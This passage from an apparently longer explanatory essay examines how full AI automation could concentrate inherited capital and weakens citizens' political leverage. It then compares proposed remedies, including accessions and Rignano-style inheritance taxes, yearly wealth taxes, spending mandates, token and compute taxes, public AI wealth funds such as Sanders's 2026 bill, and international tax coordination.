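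Scheve and Stasavage's findings suggest that ordinary people would lose a second source of influence. If governments taxed the rich heavily because they needed millions of soldiers, that reason would disappear once drones and robots could do the fighting. Governments could also use these machines to put down a revolt, without the risk that soldiers would refuse to fire.

Trammell and Patel are more optimistic. They argue that full automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work. They also expect voters to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. The experiments give this some support, though the Swiss rejected a tax on inherited capital by a huge margin.

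Trammell and Patel reply to Garfinkel that power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production. AI may let many more people cause great damage, for example with engineered viruses. Trammell and Patel do not want citizens to be able to cause catastrophes, but they think a society could deliberately give people enough power to demand a say in its laws. They compare this to the way people who became less fit after giving up physical work started going to the gym rather than returning to farm work.

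The comparison leaves out how citizens would get this power and keep it. A government would have good reason to prevent people from acquiring dangerous weapons, and most citizens would want it to. The same AI that made attacks easier could also help the authorities detect them. A threat of violence also gives the most influence to the people most willing to carry it out, rather than giving every voter an equal say over tax rates.

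In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a slower way for citizens to lose control, which doesn't require anyone to plan a coup. Governments serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. As AI takes over these functions, elections may continue, but officials have less and less reason to care about the result. Companies and governments that rely more on AI outcompete those that don't, and the owners of the most successful companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. On this view, most of the problem is preserving democracy, which Trammell and Patel take as a condition.

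California's billionaires show how the economic part of this could work even in a functioning democracy. If their fortunes were 100 times as large, they could spend 100 times as much on a campaign and still use the same share of their wealth, while a union with hardly any employed members would have almost nothing to spend.

History is only a partial test, because states have stopped needing most of their soldiers but still need their workers. Japan has had no draft since 1945 and still taxes the largest inheritances at 55%. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and has kept its estate tax. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax while it still drafted young men. So a government can keep a steep inheritance tax without needing a mass army, even if war helped create the tax.

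Retired people are perhaps the most encouraging evidence that the vote can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. They neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, because pensioners vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and so have an interest in protecting pensions. Under full automation there would be no such workers, and a government that got nearly all its revenue from a few owners might listen to those owners first.

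## Policies proposed for an economy run on AI capital

Most taxes on inherited wealth have become ineffective for one of four reasons: families put fortunes into trusts and foundations, which continue after their founders die; tax offices undervalued companies; owners moved abroad; or voters turned against the tax. Policies to keep AI fortunes from becoming hereditary will face the same problems, and no current proposal solves all four.

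### A grant for every child, paid for by heirs

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones, so that even a child whose parents have nothing gets a "baby bonus". Thomas Paine proposed a similar plan in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), using a tax on inheritances to fund a payment of £15 to everyone at age 21. A lifetime accessions tax suits such a scheme, because the government can treat the grant as everyone's first inheritance and tax large sums received on top of it.

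In the imaginary country from the first section, people leave $4.5 billion a year. If the tax collected 40% of that and 10,000 children were born each year, each child could get $180,000, or 60% of the average person's wealth. If it collected about 2%, as governments do now, each child would get $9,000.

The United States already has a much smaller grant. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a "Trump account" for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and the money stays in stock funds until the child turns 18. Household wealth averages around $570,000 per person, so the grant starts at less than 0.2% of the average. Because the account reinvests all its returns, it would grow faster than the wealth of owners who save 70% of their income. But even at a 50% return, it would reach only about 2.6% of average wealth at the time of the child's 18th birthday.

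After that, a young adult could spend the money in a year and, without wages, never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore think the government might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. Such a limit would also protect people's children, but many would resent not being able to use their own money.

An accessions tax requires valuing assets only when they change hands, which is an advantage over a yearly wealth tax. But it misses wealth in a trust that has not yet paid anyone, so the government would have to tax the trust itself, at the top rate when money goes in and again every decade or so. To deal with emigration, the law would have to cover both donors and heirs who have left the country.

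A grant gives most families a reason to support the tax, but this may not be enough. Britain put money, usually £250, into a Child Trust Fund account for each child born from September 2002. A new government that was cutting spending ended the payments within a year of taking office in 2010. Newborns can't vote, and their parents lose little when a future grant is cancelled. Japan's accessions tax was even shorter-lived, partly because of the paperwork.

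### Rignano's tax on old money

In 1901 the Italian philosopher Eugenio Rignano proposed taxing wealth more heavily each time a family passes it on. In the best-known version, the state takes a third of what people saved themselves, two thirds of what they inherited from the person who saved it, and everything that has already passed through two generations.

Suppose a founder leaves $90 million to her daughter. The daughter and then the grandson each keep what they inherit and add $30 million of their own savings.

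| Who dies | Own savings (taxed at one third) | Inherited once (two thirds) | Inherited twice (100%) | Tax | Heir receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | $90 million | none | none | $30 million | $60 million |
| Daughter | $30 million | $60 million | none | $50 million | $40 million |
| Grandson | $30 million | $20 million | $20 million | $43.3 million | $26.7 million |

None of the founder's money reaches her great-grandchild, who inherits only what the two later generations saved. Rignano hoped this would preserve the incentive to work and save, since people could still leave most of their own savings to their children. Heirs would have an extra reason to save, to replace what the state would take.

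The scheme depends on separating what people inherited from what they earned, which becomes very difficult when nobody earns wages. If the daughter's $60 million grows to $600 million while she does nothing, the law has to specify whether the extra $540 million counts as her own savings. If it does, she can pass on two thirds of it. At a 50% return, growth would soon dwarf the original inheritance, and the scheme would become a flat tax of about 33%, far below the 95% needed to stop a thrifty family's wealth from growing faster than the economy.

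The alternative is to count growth as part of the inheritance that produced it. No fortune could then outlast the founder's grandson, but it might become enormous before he died. By the growth-gap formula, a thrifty family's share of wealth grows about 20-fold per generation at a 50% return. After the taxes of one third and two thirds, the grandson would die with about 90 times the founder's share. At a 10% return, he would die with only about three quarters of the founder's share.

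Families could also avoid the higher rates by skipping generations. If the founder left her money directly to a great-grandchild, or to a trust for all her descendants, it would count as only one transfer. To prevent this, the tax office would need to set rates by the age gap between giver and recipient and treat trust assets as if they passed to new owners every 30 years. It would also have to trace the history of each fortune for two or three generations, which would give families time to move abroad.

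Many voters would probably like the principle of taxing money more lightly if the dead person had saved it themselves. But the state would take all of a farm that had been in the family for three generations, which would give campaigners against inheritance taxes a very strong example.

### Taxing capital every year

A yearly tax can cover a trust as easily as a person because it does not depend on anyone dying. The law must either charge the trust at the top rate or count its wealth as the founder's. Trammell and Patel favor a high, progressive yearly tax because they see almost no other way to keep capital ownership from becoming extremely unequal.

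American proposals for a wealth tax would apply only to very large fortunes. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax wealth above $50 million at 2% a year and wealth above $1 billion at 3%, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants 5% a year above $1 billion. Michel and Edwards (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue in *Failures of Wealth Taxation* that such rates are equivalent to very high income taxes. If a business returns 8%, a 3% wealth tax takes 38% of its income, on top of existing income taxes. An owner whose return is lower than the tax rate has to pay part of the tax out of capital.

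This objection is serious at today's returns but much weaker if returns rise. The table compares two wealth tax rates with the rate that would stop a family that saves 90% of its income from growing richer faster than owners who save 70%.

| Return | Wealth tax needed | 3% wealth tax, as share of income | 5% wealth tax, as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 2% | 30% | 50% |
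| 50% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

Warren's 3% tax is more than this family would need to pay at ordinary returns and far too little at a 50% return. A tax on income from capital would adjust automatically as returns change, because in every row the family's tax rate on its income would have to be 20 percentage points higher than the average owner's. The tax would have to include gains on assets the owner has not sold, or families could postpone it forever. The Biden administration proposed a minimum tax of 25% on income including these gains, for households worth more than $100 million.

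Measuring income is also difficult. Michel and Edwards describe how the Netherlands replaced its wealth tax in 2001 with an income tax that assumed financial assets earned 4%. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this assumption violated the property rights of people who had earned less. A yearly tax on unlisted AI companies would require either valuing them every year or accepting payment in shares.

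### Why so many countries gave up wealth taxes

The number of OECD countries with a yearly wealth tax fell from 12 in 1990 to four today: Colombia, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2021), summarizing Sarah Perret's research, gives the same starting number and largely the same repeal dates. Michel and Edwards blame the repeals on low revenue, high administrative costs and the departure of rich taxpayers. The taxes typically raised about 0.2% of GDP.

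They also point to exemptions. Nearly every country exempted pensions, and most gave preferential treatment to homes, farms and family businesses. France exempted antique cars, art, and stocks of wine and brandy. Congress would probably add similar exemptions to a comprehensive American tax, and the exemption for family businesses would cover most founders' wealth.

The evidence that wealth taxes drive people away is mixed. After Norway raised its tax in 2022, several of its richest residents moved to Switzerland. The finance ministry calculated that people who emigrated that year and the next took $14.1 billion of untaxed income with them, which would have brought in about $5 billion in tax. When Madrid stopped charging its wealth tax, its number of wealthy taxpayers rose by about 10% relative to other Spanish regions within five years. But research that Wossnig cites found that a wealth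 tax of one percentage point reduced the number of top wealth-holders by only about 2%. A country could still collect a good deal from those who stayed, at least at low rates.

People can also respond to a wealth tax without moving. In Switzerland, reported wealth fell by 4.3% for each tenth of a percentage point added to the tax. Yet the Swiss wealth tax is the most durable, having lasted since the nineteenth century, and it raises 1.1% of GDP, more than Norway's or Spain's. It is also one of the least suited to breaking up great fortunes, because its rates are below 1%, many middle-class people pay it, and Switzerland has no federal tax on capital gains.

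Michel and Edwards warn that temporary wealth taxes tend to become permanent. Spain brought its wealth tax back in 2011 as an emergency measure and still has it, and Colombia made its own permanent in 2022 after decades of intermittent use. These cases are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a tax to last long enough to limit dynastic wealth.

The Cato paper also argues that American fortunes are mostly self-made and useful for investment, and it favors a tax on consumption. The self-made argument would no longer hold once most large owners were heirs. The investment argument would become stronger, since saving would drive growth in an automated economy. But a flat consumption tax would still let the thriftiest families grow richer than the rest.

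### A wealth tax in a simulated economy

Wossnig's simulation makes wealth taxes look better than European history does. It follows 2,000 households for 600 periods as the share of tasks done by machines rises from half to about 95%. Owners pay the wealth tax partly in shares and partly in cash, and they respond to it by understating their wealth or moving some of it abroad.

A 1% tax lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to about 0.19, and rates above 2% have no further effect. Counting the wealth that owners move abroad makes almost no difference, because only about 8% of household wealth leaves even at a 5% rate.

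The simulation probably makes the tax look too effective. In the model, avoidance shrinks the taxable base by less than 1% under a 1% tax. If the response seen in Switzerland scaled in proportion to the tax rate, the same tax would shrink reported wealth by more than 40%. The model also values shares at book value and assumes that the state can take them without lowering their price, which Wossnig acknowledges as a limitation.

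A bigger problem for studying hereditary wealth is that the model replaces households that die with new ones that have little wealth, so no fortune outlasts its owner, with or without a tax. The model can be used to compare ways of limiting inequality among the living, but not to test whether a family that passes everything on would stay rich across generations under a 2% tax.

The state also ends up owning most of the economy's shares if it taxes enough and runs surpluses. So a tax meant to spread private wealth can concentrate it in the government unless the government gives the shares away.

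### Making the rich spend

Trammell and Patel also suggest slowing the growth of the largest fortunes by requiring their owners to spend a minimum amount, as American foundations already must. The state would confiscate any part of the minimum that an owner failed to spend. Requiring a family that saves 90% of its income to spend at least 30% would lower its saving rate to 70%, the same as the average owner's. The minimum should be a share of income, because a fixed share of wealth would become too easy to meet as returns rose.

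The rule needs a strict definition of spending. Buying a painting or an island only changes the form of the fortune, and giving money to a child or a family foundation keeps it available to the family. Trammell and Patel note that owners might also "spend" on research that is really an investment. Political donations use up money, but pushing billionaires to make more of them would defeat one of the rule's main purposes.

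The amounts could become absurdly large. A family with $100 billion and a 50% return would have to use up $15 billion a year. Much of this would become wages if people still had jobs, but under full automation it would mostly go to other owners of capital. The economy would lose investment, as it would under a tax, but the public would get no revenue.

A spending rule might work best for trusts, because trustees already keep accounts. The government would still have to measure the income of unlisted companies, and owners who emigrated would escape the rule unless it applied to them abroad. Trammell and Patel see an advantage in not having to call it a tax. Voters might accept it for that reason, or they might find it strange for the law to require billionaires to live more extravagantly.

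### Taxing chips, robots and tokens

Some proposals would tax the use of AI instead of its owners. In 2026 several Americans suggested a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies count to measure use. The investor Mark Cuban wanted a fixed charge per token, while Gabriel Weinberg, head of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay.

Wossnig summarizes Dave Friedman's objections. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could count fewer tokens without changing the service. Prices have also fallen about 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a $1 charge is a 10% tax. A year later, the same tokens might cost 5 cents, and the tax would be 20 times the price. A percentage surcharge avoids this problem. Both taxes would favor foreign providers unless they also applied to imports.

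Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could reduce inequality for a while, since few people own AI companies. In the long run it would barely reduce inequality, because nearly all income would go to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital. Taxes on capital or computing power would therefore remain effective, provided the government shared the revenue equally and let payments grow with capital income. Taxes on energy, land or consumption would be less effective.

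But the model leaves out differences in saving, which would concentrate ownership further over time. A flat tax on machines would slow this but not stop it. If a 40% tax lowered the return from 50% to 30%, the thrifty family's wealth would still grow faster than that of average owners, by 6 percentage points a year instead of 10.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to sell permits to build robots and computing power. Governments would limit the total, auction the permits and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would have to pay before building, which makes evasion harder than under an income tax. The permits would cover machines owned by trusts and would not require anyone to value a company. They would be much less effective if companies could build in a country that did not require them.

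### Owning a share of the machines

Universal basic capital would give everyone a share of productive capital, either directly or through a public fund. Unlike a tax-funded cash payment, it would change who owns the capital. Growiec and colleagues find it promising partly for this reason and partly because the payments would grow with the economy without further votes.

Its effect on income is easy to calculate. Suppose all income comes from capital and has a Gini coefficient of 0.9. The government moves 30% of all capital into a fund and divides the fund's income equally. The gap between any two people's incomes shrinks to 70% of what it was, since both lose 30% of their capital income and receive the same amount from the fund. Average income does not change, so

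new Gini = (1 − 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.63

That is as high as South Africa's record figure for 2014. To reach the current American income Gini of 0.42, the fund would need about 53% of all capital.

The fund also has to reinvest part of its return to keep its share of capital. If it paid out its entire 50% return while private owners saved 70% of theirs, its share of all capital would fall from 30% to about 1% in ten years. Keeping its share would mean matching that rate, reinvesting 70% of its return and paying out only 30%. It would have to save more later, as the thriftiest families came to own more of the private capital.

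If people could sell their shares or pass them on, ownership would become concentrated again. This happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many people sold theirs cheaply. In 1994, the economist John Roemer proposed a stricter system, in which every adult would get coupons to invest in competing mutual funds. People could not exchange their coupons for cash, and the coupons would return to the state when they died.

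A public fund can hold shares permanently on citizens' behalf, so unlike an inheritance tax, it does not depend on owners dying. It can accept shares without valuing them, and citizens keep their claim if a founder emigrates, though the company might move as well.

### Public stakes proposed in 2026

The largest proposal for public ownership is a bill that Sanders introduced in June. It would take half the stock of the biggest American AI companies in a one-time tax, according to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies would pay in shares (Thomson Reuters, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*), so nobody would have to agree on what the shares are worth.

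Sanders's office estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion and could pay everyone a little over $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions they thought harmful.

Even this fund would equal less than 4% of American household wealth. Sharing it equally would lower the Gini for wealth by only about 0.03, or somewhat more because owners of AI companies are richer than average. The fund would matter far more if these companies grew to own much of the economy. It would need to keep acquiring shares in new companies, or startups could eventually displace the companies it held.

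In an April policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. In July, the company was reportedly considering giving the government 5% of its shares. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion (The Next Web, 2026), or roughly $125 per American. A 5% dividend on it would pay each American about $6 a year, or around $100 if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% of its shares.

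Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to contribute too, but that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. President Trump had said in June that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake. In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

Public ownership seems popular in the United States, where 69% of survey respondents supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support would probably fall during a campaign, because the companies could outspend everyone else, as billionaires did in California.

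### When the state is the largest owner

A government that owns half of an AI company and also regulates it has a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that even a 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to restrict a new model. Ethan Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want such deals as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government control of the companies and a reason never to let them fail.

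These dangers would grow with the size of the stake. A fund without votes leaves the founders in control, much as the Korean state's shares in NXC did, while a fund with votes gives control to whoever appoints its managers. In an automated economy, a president who controlled such a fund could control much of production, and a government that funded itself from its own capital would have little need for taxpayers' consent. Norway has managed its oil wealth democratically, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

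Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits must depend largely on who votes the shares. Roemer's competing funds would spread voting power more widely than a single commission would, especially if citizens could switch between funds or vote their own shares.

Trammell and Patel add that state ownership need not mean central planning, since AI managers could run competing businesses and respond to prices. This addresses the worry about efficiency but not the one about power, and they regard keeping power widely distributed as the main reason to preserve private property at all.

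### What countries would have to agree on

Taxes on owners require governments to know who owns what. Agreements to exchange bank information already cover more than a hundred countries, but a wealth tax would also need registers of the people behind trusts, shell companies and private AI firms. Countries would then have to agree on a common definition of wealth and on which country may tax someone who moves abroad.

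The global minimum tax on large companies shows how governments can enforce such an agreement. More than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum in 2021. If a company earns $1 billion in a country that charges 5%, other countries can collect the missing $100 million, so the company gains nothing from the low rate. But in January 2026, governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules. Those companies own much of the world's AI capital, so a system that exempts them would not be enough to tax it.

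Progress on taxing personal wealth has been slower. In 2024, Brazil proposed a global minimum tax on billionaires to the G20, a group of large economies. The economist Gabriel Zucman designed it so that billionaires would pay at least 2% of their wealth each year, counting their income tax. G20 leaders promised to cooperate on taxing the very rich but did not adopt the tax. A 2% rate would be too low if returns reached 50%.

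For countries without their own AI companies, the problem is foreign ownership. In Wossnig's simulation, foreign owners of AI charge fees for its use and gradually buy up the importing country's capital, until they own about 70% of it. The country can reach these owners by taxing AI sales, or fees as they leave the country, but not by taxing residents' wealth.

Basic capital could work in a similar way. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales. If the required stake were 30% and a company made a fifth of its sales in Germany, a German fund would get 6% of the company's shares, wherever it was based. The company could avoid this only by giving up its German customers.

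Any such threat works only if owners need the market, and they might not if a tax haven grew large enough. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help governments detect cheating and keep their promises. Governments would have the best chance of reaching an agreement while AI owners still needed foreign customers, electricity and chips.

### Acting before the fortunes grow

Acting early also has domestic advantages. A public stake is cheap before anyone knows which companies will win, and it works partly as insurance. A founder who gives up 5% of a company worth $1 billion loses $50 million. If the company becomes a thousand times as valuable, the stake is worth $50 billion, and the public gets it without having to win another vote. By then, the owner would have far more money to fight a new tax.

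Alaska amended its constitution to create an oil fund in 1976, a year before its pipeline opened, and Norway set up a fund in 1990, six years before the first deposit. Both funds still exist. Neither government had to take wealth from established owners, because each already owned much of the oil. AI companies have private owners, and some are already among the most valuable companies in the world, so it is too late to act before any fortunes exist.

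Alaska's experience also suggests that an early law promising citizens only a dividend would be easier to weaken than one that gave them ownership and required their consent to sell it. The state constitution prevents politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it does not guarantee the yearly payment to residents. When oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half. Later payments have usually been below the amount set by the old formula, while the principal has remained protected.

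Adopting a policy early doesn't guarantee that it will last, because a legislature can repeal most of what an earlier one enacted. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax after more than a century. Constitutional rules are harder to remove, but opponents can use them too, as California's new ban on wealth taxes shows. Lawmakers acting early would also have to guess future returns on capital. A 2% wealth tax written into a constitution today could become almost useless if returns rise sharply, so it would be safer to set the rate as a share of capital income, or to give the public stock that gains value as the companies grow.
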